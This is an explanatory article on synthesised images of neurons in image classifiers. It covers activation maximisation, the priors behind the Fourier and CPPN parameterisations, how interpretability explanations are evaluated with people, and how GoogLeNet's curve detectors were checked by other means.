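# Do synthesised images of neurons help people understand what a neural network has learned?

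## What is a synthesised image of a neuron, and what would count as helping?

Feature visualisation is a way of studying neural networks that recognise images. A computer program starts from random noise and changes the picture step by step until one chosen part of the network responds to it strongly. Researchers then show people the picture as an explanation of what that part has learned. The wider technique of optimising an input from scratch to produce a chosen response is called feature synthesis. Researchers disagree about the worth of these pictures. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) describe a "great controversy" over how accurately the pictures represent a network's inner workings.

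### Networks and their units

An image classifier takes a picture and gives a score to each category on a fixed list. Many of the classifiers in this literature learned from ImageNet, whose training set has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, such as bullfrog, ladle and cicada. A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The first layer combines these numbers into new ones, the second layer combines the results again, and so on up to the last layer, which produces the scores. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how each layer combines its inputs. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels people gave the photographs.

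A neuron is one of the values that a layer computes, and its activation is the size of that value for a given picture. In a convolutional network, the type behind most of the experiments on feature visualisation, a layer applies the same small detector at every position in the image. All the neurons that share a detector make up a channel. The word "unit" covers both a single neuron and a whole channel. For a channel the activation is an average: if $A_{ij}(x)$ is the response to picture $x$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of an $h \times w$ grid, then

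$$a(x) = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\sum_{j=1}^{w} A_{ij}(x).$$

A class unit is the output unit that scores one category, and we know its job from its label. The "bell pepper" unit, for example, should score high for bell peppers. Inner units, in the hidden layers before the output, have only an index, such as "layer mixed4a, unit 11", and nobody assigns them a job. According to Google Research's short 2017 announcement of the article *Feature Visualization*, the layers of the classifier GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) detect edges first, then textures, patterns, parts of objects and whole objects. *Curve Detectors*, a later article on the same network, describes a group of inner units that respond to curves of any colour or brightness. Each unit responds most to curves of one orientation, and gradually less as the curve turns away from it. The network was trained only to label images correctly,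 so the curve detectors were a by-product that people had to discover.

### Activation maximisation

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem with brain cells. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording a cell in its visual cortex, and found that edges at a certain angle made the cell fire. The obvious equivalent for an artificial network is to run a large set of photographs through it and keep those that excite a unit most, often the top nine, as the unit's natural exemplars. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, explain that if a unit responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch, a viewer can't tell from the photograph alone whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch.

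Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, had already run into this difficulty, and they noticed that nothing obliged them to search among existing images. They treated the matter as an optimisation problem over all possible images and named it activation maximisation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} a(x).$$

The synthesised image is the one that produces the highest activation among all images $x$ with a fixed overall magnitude $\rho$. Without such a limit, an optimiser could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$. Under a fixed magnitude, this sum is largest when $x$ points in the same direction as $w$, so the best image is a scaled copy of the unit's own weights. Deeper units have no such formula, so the optimiser searches step by step. It starts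 with random pixels, computes the gradient (how much the activation would rise or fall with a tiny change to each pixel), moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Training a network uses the same calculus but changes the weights, which stay fixed here.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks trained on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes. For a given unit, the optimiser mostly reached roughly the same pattern from nine random starting points. This surprised them, since a unit in the third layer could in principle have many separate peaks in its activation. They took it as a sign that one picture characterises a unit well. That was a reasonable conclusion for those networks, but it isn't a safe one for ImageNet classifiers, where one unit may respond to several kinds of thing.

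Larger networks brought another obstacle. If the optimiser pursues activation alone, it usually ends with high-frequency noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a classifier labels "bell pepper" and in which a person can recognise nothing. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty $R(x)$ for images of an unwanted kind:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl(a(x) - R(x)\bigr).$$

Each step of the climb then becomes

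$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set how far the picture moves towards higher activation and towards a lower penalty. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. Any such built-in preference for some images over others is a prior. The parameterisation, meaning the set of numbers that the optimiser adjusts and the rule that turns them into pixels, can act as a prior too.

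*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) brought the method to a wide audience, with pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet and the code to make them. For class units, it recommends maximising the raw score rather than the probability derived from it, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes. The method is still in use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises an objective minus a weighted penalty to make pictures of the neurons that contribute to a prediction.

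### The claim about causes

Olah and colleagues argue for synthesising images rather than relying on photographs because optimisation separates what causes a unit to fire from what merely correlates with the causes. Birds and branches appear together in photographs, so a unit that responds only to birds will have exemplars full of branches. The optimiser doesn't copy photographs. It changes pixels when doing so raises the activation or lowers the penalty, so nothing leads it to draw a branch if branches don't raise the activation. Any recognisable content in the picture should then be there because the unit responds to it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, give the example of a unit that might respond either to a dog's eye or to a dog's whole face. Photographs rarely show one without the other,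 but a synthesised image could show an eye alone.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) still calls the method a powerful tool for decoding what neurons respond to. But the penalty, which acts as a prior, is a weak point in the argument. With no prior, everything in the image is there because it raises the activation, but the image is usually unreadable. A strong prior makes the image readable, but some of what a person recognises may then come from the prior. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and place photographs at the far end of the same scale, as the most realistic images and the most prone to misleading correlations. Zimmermann and colleagues also doubt the method on mathematical grounds, because knowing where a function reaches its maximum does not, in general, show how it behaves elsewhere.

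The 2017 article also claims less than its reputation suggests. It concludes that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and should be used alongside other tools. One of its examples shows why. A synthesised image for a GoogLeNet unit contained two eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When the program generated several images optimised to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, which made fur texture seem a better explanation. Photographs supported this explanation, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour were similar enough to dog fur to activate the unit. Olah and colleagues readily acknowledge that photographs have the advantage of showing what activates a unit weakly and moderately as well as what activates it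 most.

### What "helping" can mean

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers mostly evaluated explanations by some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed tasks in which a person can be right or wrong. If we apply their proposals to synthesised images, we get three separate abilities that an image might give someone.

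One test of understanding is whether a person can predict which new image will excite a unit. If the unit's synthesised images show orange and black stripes, someone who understands them should expect a photograph of a tiger to excite it more than a photograph of a beach. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this kind of task forward simulation. Borowski and colleagues used it in their experiment, showing participants reference images (the explanation) and asking which of two new photographs strongly excited the unit. Participants who saw synthesised images scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, but natural exemplars helped more. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that a participant can choose correctly without understanding the unit, by ruling out a photograph that is clearly not what it responds to. They instead ask people to click on the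 place in a new image where a feature is active, or to describe the feature in their own words.

In another test, people predict how a change to an image will affect a unit's activation. For example, they might see a photograph of a dog with a grey square over its eyes and a copy with the square over its muzzle, and choose which square lowers the activation more. Someone who mistakes an eye detector for a face detector will often pass the forward test, since nearly every photograph of a dog's face also contains its eyes, but has no basis for choosing correctly here. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that predicting the effect of an intervention is central to causal understanding, which makes this the fairest test of the claim that synthesised images isolate causes. The task comes from what Doshi-Velez and Kim call counterfactual simulation, in which participants work out what to change in an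 input to obtain a desired output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) instead has people predict a model's behaviour on inputs that have already been edited, because that is easier to do at scale.

**Finding a flaw that nobody has pointed out.** Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained a classifier to label photographs containing a fork as "cicada", an insect. A planted flaw like this, in which a known trigger causes a known wrong answer, is called a trojan. An inspector who doesn't know about the forks can't find the flaw by studying a set of photographs that contains none. Feature synthesis doesn't depend on a collection of photographs, so a picture made to excite the "cicada" class unit could in principle contain something fork-like, though the inspector would still have to notice it and recognise it as a fork. Finding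 an unknown flaw is the ability closest to what a safety check needs. Unlike participants in the two prediction tasks, who choose among candidates supplied by the experimenter, the inspector has to know what to be suspicious of.

Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. A picture could help people sort new photographs without helping them say which part of a photograph matters. It could also help them find a faulty trigger but teach them very little about any inner unit.

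### Why a meaningful look is not enough

A synthesised image that resembles a dog's head makes viewers feel strongly that they have understood something. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that this feeling is not evidence of understanding, because a vivid graphic can produce it whether or not the graphic is faithful to the network. They list three assumptions that pictures of single units encourage, each of which can be false even when the picture is convincing: that the picture is representative of the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a clearly defined part of what the network does, and that the unit is representative of the network as a whole.

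Their example of the picture failing to represent the unit comes from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár. The "optimal" input for a unit that responds to random static may be a plain grey square. Suppose the unit's activation is $a(x) = -\|x-\mu\|^2/2\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ is uniform mid-grey and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the static's deviations from grey. The maximum is zero, at exactly $x = \mu$. A typical sample of static deviates by about $\sigma$ in every one of its $d$ numbers, so its activation is close to $-d/2$, which is about −75,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Photographs whose contrast exceeds $\sigma$ score lower still. In a collection of static and such photographs, the unit's top exemplars would all be static, but activation maximisation would correctly return a blank grey square that resembles none of them.

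Leavitt and Morcos also draw on the history of saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Other researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and found that the maps from several saliency methods hardly changed. The maps mostly traced edges, which people find meaningful. This history shows that plausible pictures can circulate for years before anyone checks whether they depend on what the network learned. It does not apply directly to synthesised images, which the optimiser builds from the network's own gradients, and Leavitt and Morcos report no new experiment on such images.

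They propose turning a picture into a claim that could be shown to be false. They consider it a weak hypothesis that some image strongly excites a unit, since this reveals little about how the network functions. A strong hypothesis about units that detect curves would be that switching them off lowers accuracy on round objects, and lowers it more for units that are more selective for curves. They also ask for controlled experiments with human participants whenever a method is meant to inform humans. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to current methods and require that claims about a network's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

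There is now some direct evidence that people can feel they understand a feature when they don't. Colin and colleagues showed participants features from six vision transformers, a newer family of image networks, using a synthesised image, nine photographs and heatmaps for each feature. Participants were most confident in their descriptions for a model called DINOv2, but it ranked last of the six both on locating features in new images and on agreement between participants' descriptions. The study covered only six models, and participants saw all the materials together, so we can't tell how much of the misplaced confidence came from the synthesised images.

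## How do the Fourier and CPPN parameterisations shape the picture?

Most readable pictures of units come from optimising a set of parameters that generate the image, rather than the pixels themselves. The two best-known methods are the Fourier parameterisation, which builds the image from waves, and the CPPN parameterisation, which generates it with a small neural network. Researchers adopted them largely because optimising pixels directly produces noisy images.

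### Why adjusting pixels gives noise

The optimiser follows the gradient, which in an image network is full of fine-grained variation. Many convolutional layers apply their detector only at every second position (a stride of two). If the detector is three pixels wide, half of the pixels along a row feed into two responses and the rest into only one. The gradient sums these contributions, so it tends to be larger at every second pixel. Pooling layers, which often keep only the largest value in each small block, also pass the gradient back unevenly. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues trace an important part of the noise in synthesised images to the checkerboard patterns that such layers create in the gradient, although they say they don't fully understand why the noise forms.

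The network's sensitivity to fine patterns adds to the noise. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, connect the noise with adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network changes its answer. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and changing each one by an unnoticeable amount can change the activation greatly if all the changes push it in the same direction. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, note that the high-frequency patterns appear less often in networks that resist adversarial examples, which fits this explanation. According to Olah and colleagues, a long enough run tends to bring out some of what the unit really detects, but the noise still dominates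 the picture.

### Penalties, random shifts and variety

Instead of subtracting a total variation penalty, a program can blur the image slightly at every step, which Nguyen and colleagues write as

$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $r$ is the blurring operation. Both remedies have the same drawback. A sharp edge between a dark and a light region also consists partly of high frequencies, so a method that suppresses these frequencies softens real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel only with neighbours of similar colour, preserves edges somewhat better. Some researchers blur the gradient instead of the image. Fine detail can then still build up if the gradient asks for it consistently over many steps.

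Random transformations work differently. Before each step the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount, so the optimiser has to find an image that excites the unit on average over these changes:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[a(\tau(x))\bigr],$$

where $\tau$ is a randomly chosen transformation. This property is called transformation robustness. We can see why it helps by considering the checkerboard. The pattern of strong and weak gradients is fixed to the network's grid. When the image shifts by one pixel, the strong gradients fall on pixels that previously received weak ones, and over many random shifts the unevenness averages out. An eye or a patch of fur still excites the unit after a shift of a few pixels, so the optimiser keeps it.

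For most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, the program ran 2,560 steps. At each step it added a 16-pixel border, shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5% either way, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the border. Fel and colleagues report that deeper networks generally need more and larger transformations.

Neither remedy helps with a unit that responds to several kinds of thing, because the optimiser often arrives at similar pictures from different random starts. Olah and colleagues therefore optimise several images together and add a term that rewards variety. For each image $m$ they compute a table of which channels in a layer are active together, regardless of where in the image:

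$$G^{(m)}_{ij} = \sum_{p} A_i^{(m)}(p)\, A_j^{(m)}(p),$$

where $A_i^{(m)}(p)$ is the response of channel $i$ at position $p$. The diversity term is the negative of the similarity between these tables, summed over all pairs of images:

$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n \neq m} \frac{G^{(m)} \cdot G^{(n)}}{\|G^{(m)}\|\,\|G^{(n)}\|}.$$

The dog-fur example used this term. For another GoogLeNet unit, it produced pictures of several types of ball. But Olah and colleagues warn that pushing the pictures to differ can make features unrelated to the unit, such as eyes, appear in them. Nguyen and colleagues add that nobody knows how different the pictures should be, or which measure of difference to use.

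### How a change of parameters changes the picture

The optimiser can adjust any set of numbers, provided that a small change in the numbers causes a small, computable change in the image. Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, point out that the choice can alter the result considerably even though the quantity being maximised stays the same. A short calculation shows how. Let $w$ be the parameters, and let the matrix $J$ record how much each pixel changes when each parameter changes. One step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\eta J^{\top}\nabla a$, where $\nabla a$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The image therefore changes by approximately

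$$\Delta x \approx \eta\, J J^{\top} \nabla a.$$

If the parameters are the pixels themselves, $J$ has no effect and the image moves straight along the noisy gradient. With any other parameters, $JJ^{\top}$ filters the gradient before it changes the image, and the Fourier and CPPN parameterisations filter it in different ways.

### The Fourier parameterisation

Any image is a sum of waves. A wave here is a pattern of stripes with a certain direction and a certain number of cycles across the image, which is its spatial frequency. Low frequencies make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies make up fine texture and the sharpness of edges. For an image $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high, the inverse Fourier transform adds the waves together, separately for each colour channel:

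$$x(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{WH}}\sum_{u=0}^{W-1}\sum_{v=0}^{H-1} X[u,v]\; e^{\,i2\pi(up/W + vq/H)}.$$

Each coefficient $X[u,v]$ is a complex number that holds the strength of one wave and its phase, meaning how far the stripes are shifted sideways. The optimiser does not adjust these coefficients directly. It adjusts numbers $z$, and the program multiplies each by a fixed scale factor $s$ before applying the transform:

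$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(s \odot z),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The scale factor falls as frequency rises. The programmer ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, adapted code from Lucid, the software that Olah and colleagues released, and there $s$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\max(f,\, 1/N)},$$

where $f$ is the frequency in cycles per pixel and $N$ is the longer side of the image. A wave with $k$ cycles across a square image thus gets a factor proportional to $1/k$. The limit of $1/N$ prevents a division by zero for the uniform component, which has no cycles at all. The rule imitates photographs, in which the strength of the waves also falls roughly as one over their frequency. As a result, even the random starting image looks cloudy rather than grainy.

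The scale factor matters more than it might seem, because it acts twice. Let $G_k$ be the part of the pixel gradient that belongs to a wave with $k$ cycles. Since $X_k = s_k z_k$, the gradient with respect to $z_k$ is $s_k G_k$, and the step in $z_k$ is $\eta s_k G_k$. The program multiplies this step by $s_k$ again to make the image, so

$$\Delta X_k = s_k\,\Delta z_k = \eta\, s_k^2\, G_k.$$

With $s_k = 1/k$, a wave with 1 cycle moves $50^2 = 2{,}500$ times as far as a wave with 50 cycles for the same pixel gradient. Most programs use the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's usual gradient. Every $z_k$ then moves by about the same amount, $\eta$, and only the second multiplication by $s_k$ still has an effect. The image component moves by about $\eta s_k$, so the ratio falls from 2,500 to about 50.

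This calculation also shows that writing the image as a sum of waves has little effect without the scale factor $s$. If $s$ were 1 at every frequency, plain gradient ascent would give $\Delta X_k = \eta G_k$, the same update as when the optimiser adjusts pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the Fourier formulation as inherently suppressing high-frequency noise, but their published formula contains no scale factor. Any smoothness in their pictures would therefore have to come from the random transformations they also apply, or from a detail of the program that the formula omits.

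Colour gets a similar adjustment. In photographs, red, green and blue mostly rise and fall together, so brightness varies much more than hue. Olah and colleagues measured this correlation in the training images and built it into the parameterisation. In ryanholbrook's version, each pixel has three adjustable numbers that roughly control its brightness, red–blue balance and green–magenta balance. The same change in each number shifts brightness about 3.6 times as far as the red–blue balance and 7.5 times as far as the green–magenta balance. The program then squashes the values into the range a screen can display.

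### The same peaks, reached by a different path

The Fourier parameterisation slows the high frequencies down but still allows them. Every scale factor is greater than zero, so any image can be produced by some $z$, and the gradient $s_k G_k$ is zero exactly when $G_k$ is zero. The activation therefore peaks at the same images whether the optimiser adjusts pixels or $z$. The parameterisation changes which of the many peaks the optimiser climbs. Starting from faint noise, a pixel optimiser heads towards a nearby peak, where the image consists largely of fine grain. A Fourier optimiser changes the broad shapes a lot before it changes the fine grain much, so it climbs a different peak.

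Mordvintsev and colleagues illustrate the point with a small example. An optimiser adjusts $x$ to minimise $(x^2-1)^2$ and $y$ to minimise $(y^2-1)^2$, so each should settle at 1 or −1. From random starting points, the four combinations are equally likely. Suppose instead that the optimiser adjusts a shared number $c$ and two separate numbers $u$ and $v$, with $x = c + u$ and $y = c + v$. A push to increase $x$ now also pushes $c$ up, and therefore $y$. All four combinations are still solutions, but more starting points lead to the two in which $x$ and $y$ have the same sign.

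In practice, the optimiser usually stops before it reaches any peak. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether the scaling only speeds up optimisation or also leads to different pictures. Pixel optimisation kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it may just be very slow. But when they turned off all the other remedies, the scaling still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

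Fine grain will still appear if the gradient keeps pointing towards it for long enough. At Adam's step size of 0.05, a parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign can travel about 128 in 2,560 steps, whereas one whose gradient changes sign at random drifts only about 2.5. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which starts from a photograph rather than from noise, reports that on InceptionV1 optimising pixels tended to produce adversarial noise, while the Fourier version kept high frequencies under control. Fel and colleagues made ten Fourier pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, averaged the strength of each frequency, and found much more energy at high frequencies than in photographs. They had not seen this in older networks such as VGG, and they suggest that the scale factor no longer works when a model is too deep.

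### Compositional pattern-producing networks

The CPPN parameterisation puts a second neural network between the optimiser and the image. This network takes the coordinates of one pixel and returns its colour:

$$(x,y) \;\xrightarrow{\text{CPPN}}\; (r,g,b).$$

Running the CPPN once for every position on a grid produces the whole image. CPPN stands for compositional pattern-producing network, because it builds a pattern by applying simple functions one after another. This is the established name, though Casper and colleagues expand the C as "convolutional". Kenneth Stanley introduced these networks in 2007 to study how natural development encodes form, and he improved them by simulated evolution. Mordvintsev and colleagues instead pass the classifier's gradient back through the image into the CPPN, and the optimiser adjusts only the CPPN's weights.

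The published code uses eight layers. Each layer computes 24 weighted sums and passes every sum $b$ through two functions,

$$\phi(b) = \left(\frac{\arctan b}{0.67},\; \frac{(\arctan b)^2}{0.6}\right),$$

so the next layer receives 48 numbers. A last layer turns these into three colour values between 0 and 1. The horizontal and vertical coordinates both run from $-\sqrt3$ to $\sqrt3$. The eight layers and the output layer have $72 + 7 \times 1{,}176 + 147 = 8{,}451$ weights in total, compared with 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224 colour image. The weights of the last layer start at zero, so the picture begins as plain grey instead of noise. The code then runs Adam for about 500 steps without any random shifts or rotations, since the network is enough of a restraint by itself.

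A CPPN with 8,451 weights can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images. The optimiser looks for the best image within that fraction, which usually isn't an optimum among all images. The CPPN is therefore a different kind of prior from the Fourier one, because it changes the set of optima.

A CPPN favours smooth images because neighbouring pixels have almost the same coordinates, differing by about 0.016 on the 224-pixel grid. To change from black to white between adjacent pixels, the network's output would need a slope of about 64, and a checkerboard would need that slope to reverse at every pixel. Long contours are much easier to produce because the arctan function levels off for large inputs. A large weight therefore turns a gradual ramp into something close to a step, and one such step can draw a boundary across the whole image. Fur or gravel needs a great many separate boundaries,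 and the network has too few weights to draw them all. Mordvintsev and colleagues compare the results to light paintings, which artists make by bending coloured beams with prisms and mirrors. Each weight affects the whole picture, so the main shapes appear first during optimisation and finer details appear later.

Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez (2019), in *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis*, measured what these networks fail to draw. They had a CPPN of this design reproduce known images instead of exciting a unit, so any error came from the CPPN or its optimisation. It missed some of the edges in one patch of a honeycomb, and it smeared tiger fur and scales. They then extended the CPPN to output the strengths of several waves at each pixel instead of a single colour. This reduced the average error, measured on the responses of a VGG classifier, from 160,000 to 107,000. The CPPN had even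 more trouble generating new textures. For a texture of bubbles, it captured little beyond the approximate colours.

We can infer that a CPPN picture is poor evidence against a unit's preference for fine texture. If a unit responds to tiger fur, its CPPN picture may show smooth orange and black bands, because the CPPN can draw bands but has difficulty with hairs. Mordvintsev and colleagues report that deeper CPPNs give finer detail, and that the choice of activation function strongly influences the picture. Two researchers could therefore obtain noticeably different pictures of the same unit by choosing different CPPNs.

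A CPPN picture has no fixed resolution. A researcher can optimise it at 224 by 224 pixels, then render it at 800 by 800 by giving the trained CPPN a denser grid of coordinates. The enlargement is smooth, but the extra pixels are only interpolation. The classifier never received the larger version during optimisation, so the added detail gives no further information about the unit.

### One class drawn both ways

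Casper and colleagues used both parameterisations on the classifier they had trained to label photographs of forks as "cicada". They made the pictures with the software library Lucent. By default, its Fourier parameterisation uses the $1/f$ scale factor and its CPPN has the same eight layers of 24 channels. For each parameterisation, they synthesised 100 images to excite the "cicada" class unit and kept the ten that scored best.

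Both sets of images were made for the same class unit in the same network, so any consistent difference between them comes from the method. A Fourier image starts as faint, cloudy noise. Distant parts of the frame can change fairly independently, so the optimiser can place fragments in many places at once. A CPPN image starts as plain grey, and changes spread over the whole frame, which favours a few large shapes with clean outlines.

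Both insects and forks raise this unit's score. A fork is mostly a few long edges around plain metal, which a CPPN can draw with few weights. A cicada's veined wings require finer detail, which suits the Fourier version better. If a fork-like outline appeared only in the CPPN pictures, both sets could still correctly show something that raises the score. Across all twelve planted flaws, participants identified the trigger more often from CPPN pictures of the class unit than from Fourier ones. A preference for clear outlines might explain this, but Casper and colleagues didn't test it.

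### Recognisable or faithful

Some part of every synthesised picture comes from the prior and not from the unit. With an explicit penalty $R(x)$, the optimiser comes to rest where the two pulls balance:

$$\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial R(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Where changes to the image don't affect the unit's activation, the penalty alone determines what the viewer sees. A total variation penalty leaves such an area flat. In a Fourier picture, a wave that doesn't affect the unit keeps its random starting value. A CPPN can add shapes that don't affect the unit, because changing a weight to improve one region also changes the others. To a viewer, these shapes look as deliberate as the rest of the image.

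Mordvintsev and colleagues devised a partial check on which parts of a picture a single neuron needs. They give every pixel an adjustable opacity, place the picture over a new random background at each step, and multiply the activation by one minus the average opacity. This favours making a region transparent unless the neuron needs it. The check is less useful for whole channels, because every position in the image counts towards a channel's activation and the picture tends to fill with copies of the same pattern.

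Nguyen and colleagues compare pictures made under different priors for the "bell pepper" class unit, and these show the trade-off between readable and faithful pictures. Penalties and blurring tend to give several pieces of pepper scattered over the frame. The network may have learned only local signs, such as shiny green skin, and never the shape of a whole pepper. Or the optimiser, working pixel by pixel, may be bad at composing a whole object, so a weak prior can make a network look as if it has learned less than it has. A much stronger prior is a generator, a network trained to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The optimiser adjusts the code, and the pictures have more natural colours and more coherent objects. But if such a picture shows a whole pepper, the shape could have come from the classifier or from the generator, so a strong prior can make the classifier look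 as if it has learned more than it has.

Researchers differ on how serious the problem is for generators. Fel and colleagues think the generator's contribution cannot be separated from that of the network under study, and they exclude such methods from their comparison. Nguyen and colleagues accept the risk but report that their generator could also produce blurred and cut-up images when a network responded to such images. This shows that the generator did not make every picture look like a good photograph, but it doesn't establish where the content of any particular picture came from.

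The same difficulty affects comparisons between networks. Zhu and Cangelosi found that Fourier pictures of a vision transformer were more abstract and diffuse than those of three convolutional networks, and attributed this to the way transformers combine information from the whole image. But Fel and colleagues had already shown that the Fourier prior controls noise less well on a vision transformer than on older networks. The diffuse pictures may therefore reflect the prior as well as what the transformer has learned.

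Casper and colleagues recommend using several methods together because each has a different prior. If a striped pattern appears in both the Fourier and the CPPN pictures of a unit, neither prior is likely to have produced it alone. But both priors favour broad, smooth shapes, so agreement between the pictures doesn't help us interpret a unit that responds mainly to fine texture. Activation strength doesn't show which picture is more faithful either, because unreadable noise can also activate the unit strongly.

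## What have researchers learned from synthesised images that other tests confirmed?

A reader can't tell from a synthesised image how much of its content came from the prior, so the best evidence for the method comes from cases in which researchers took an idea from an image and then checked it another way. The most thorough check concerns the curve detectors of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI examined ten units in one layer, mixed3b, which took months instead of the week they had expected.

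### What the pictures of the curve detectors suggested

The pictures of these units show curves, and each unit has its own orientation. The two sides of a curve have bright, opposite hues, and short lines stick out at right angles to it, an effect that Cammarata and colleagues call combing. They got curves every time, even with the diversity term switched on.

The researchers wanted to defend four claims about the curve-detecting units: that curves themselves make the units fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves; that the units respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that they have no second, unrelated function; and that together they respond to curves in every orientation.

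The pictures give most support to the claim about causes, but the overview article *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) goes too far in arguing that they establish a causal link, because the usual priors also favour long, smooth contours. However, a prior that is the same for every unit would not explain why one unit's picture shows an upward-facing arc and another's shows a sideways arc. These differences in orientation most likely come from the network.

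The pictures are weaker evidence for the other claims. If a unit were polysemantic, meaning it responded about equally to curves and to something else, the diversity term should have brought out the other thing, but a weaker second response could easily stay hidden. A single best image also can't show how the unit responds to a thin grey curve, or how far a curve can turn before the unit stops firing. Cammarata and colleagues acknowledge that nothing replaces looking at a unit's responses to real photographs.

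### Photographs at every level of activation

They did this for unit 379. Like the other units in its layer, it computes a weighted sum and then replaces any negative result with zero, so it fires only when the sum is positive. The sum averages about −200 over the dataset, and the unit fires in 11% of cases. Strong activations are exponentially rarer than weak ones.

The photographs that most excited the neuron contained curves like the one in its synthesised image. Weak activations came from imperfect curves, which were too flat or slightly off the preferred orientation. Input sums near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. One would expect this graded pattern from a curve detector, and the top nine photographs alone could not have revealed it.

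Many of the strongest exemplars were clocks, however, so the unit might have been a clock detector. To find out, Cammarata and colleagues traced each activation back one layer. The sum is

$$z = \sum_i w_i a_i + b,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the previous layer, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. The product $w_i a_i$ is therefore that unit's exact contribution. They then synthesised an image to excite the previous layer's units in proportion to the size of these contributions, and it showed the curves in the photograph. The arithmetic is independent of the earlier pictures, but the display isn't, because it uses feature synthesis again.

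Cammarata also labelled more than 800 photographs by hand, taking a fixed number from each band of activation without seeing the activations themselves. He labelled each one as a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve of opposing orientation or an unrelated image. The labels separated clearly by activation, but the unit also fired for many photographs where he had seen no suitable curve. The contribution pictures showed subtle curves in many of these, and the article suggests that unit 379 may detect curves better than people do. Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages from looking at so many curves, which made faint ones hard to judge. Both explanations are plausible, but accepting them means using synthesised images to overrule labels that were supposed to test a reading of synthesised images. Having a second person label the same photographs would have been a cleaner check.

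Most of the images that would count as curves produced little or no activation, partly because weak responses far outnumber strong ones. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation by its size, as an estimate of how much it affects the rest of the network. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and misfires on noisy images. The result is consistent with a curve detector, but the other 45% could include behaviour that the synthesised image doesn't show.

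### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

Researchers rotated the exemplars to test whether each unit prefers a particular orientation. As a photograph turned, the original unit's response fell and the unit for the next orientation began to fire. The ten units cover the circle of orientations, except for two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other units that respond to two orientations at once help fill these gaps.

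Photographs don't come with a measured radius or angle, so the researchers also drew their own curves, as neuroscientists do when they study visual cells. The drawings that produced the strongest activations reached up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and their orientation and curvature resembled those in the synthesised image. This is the most direct confirmation of the synthesised image, because the drawings contain little besides a curve. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

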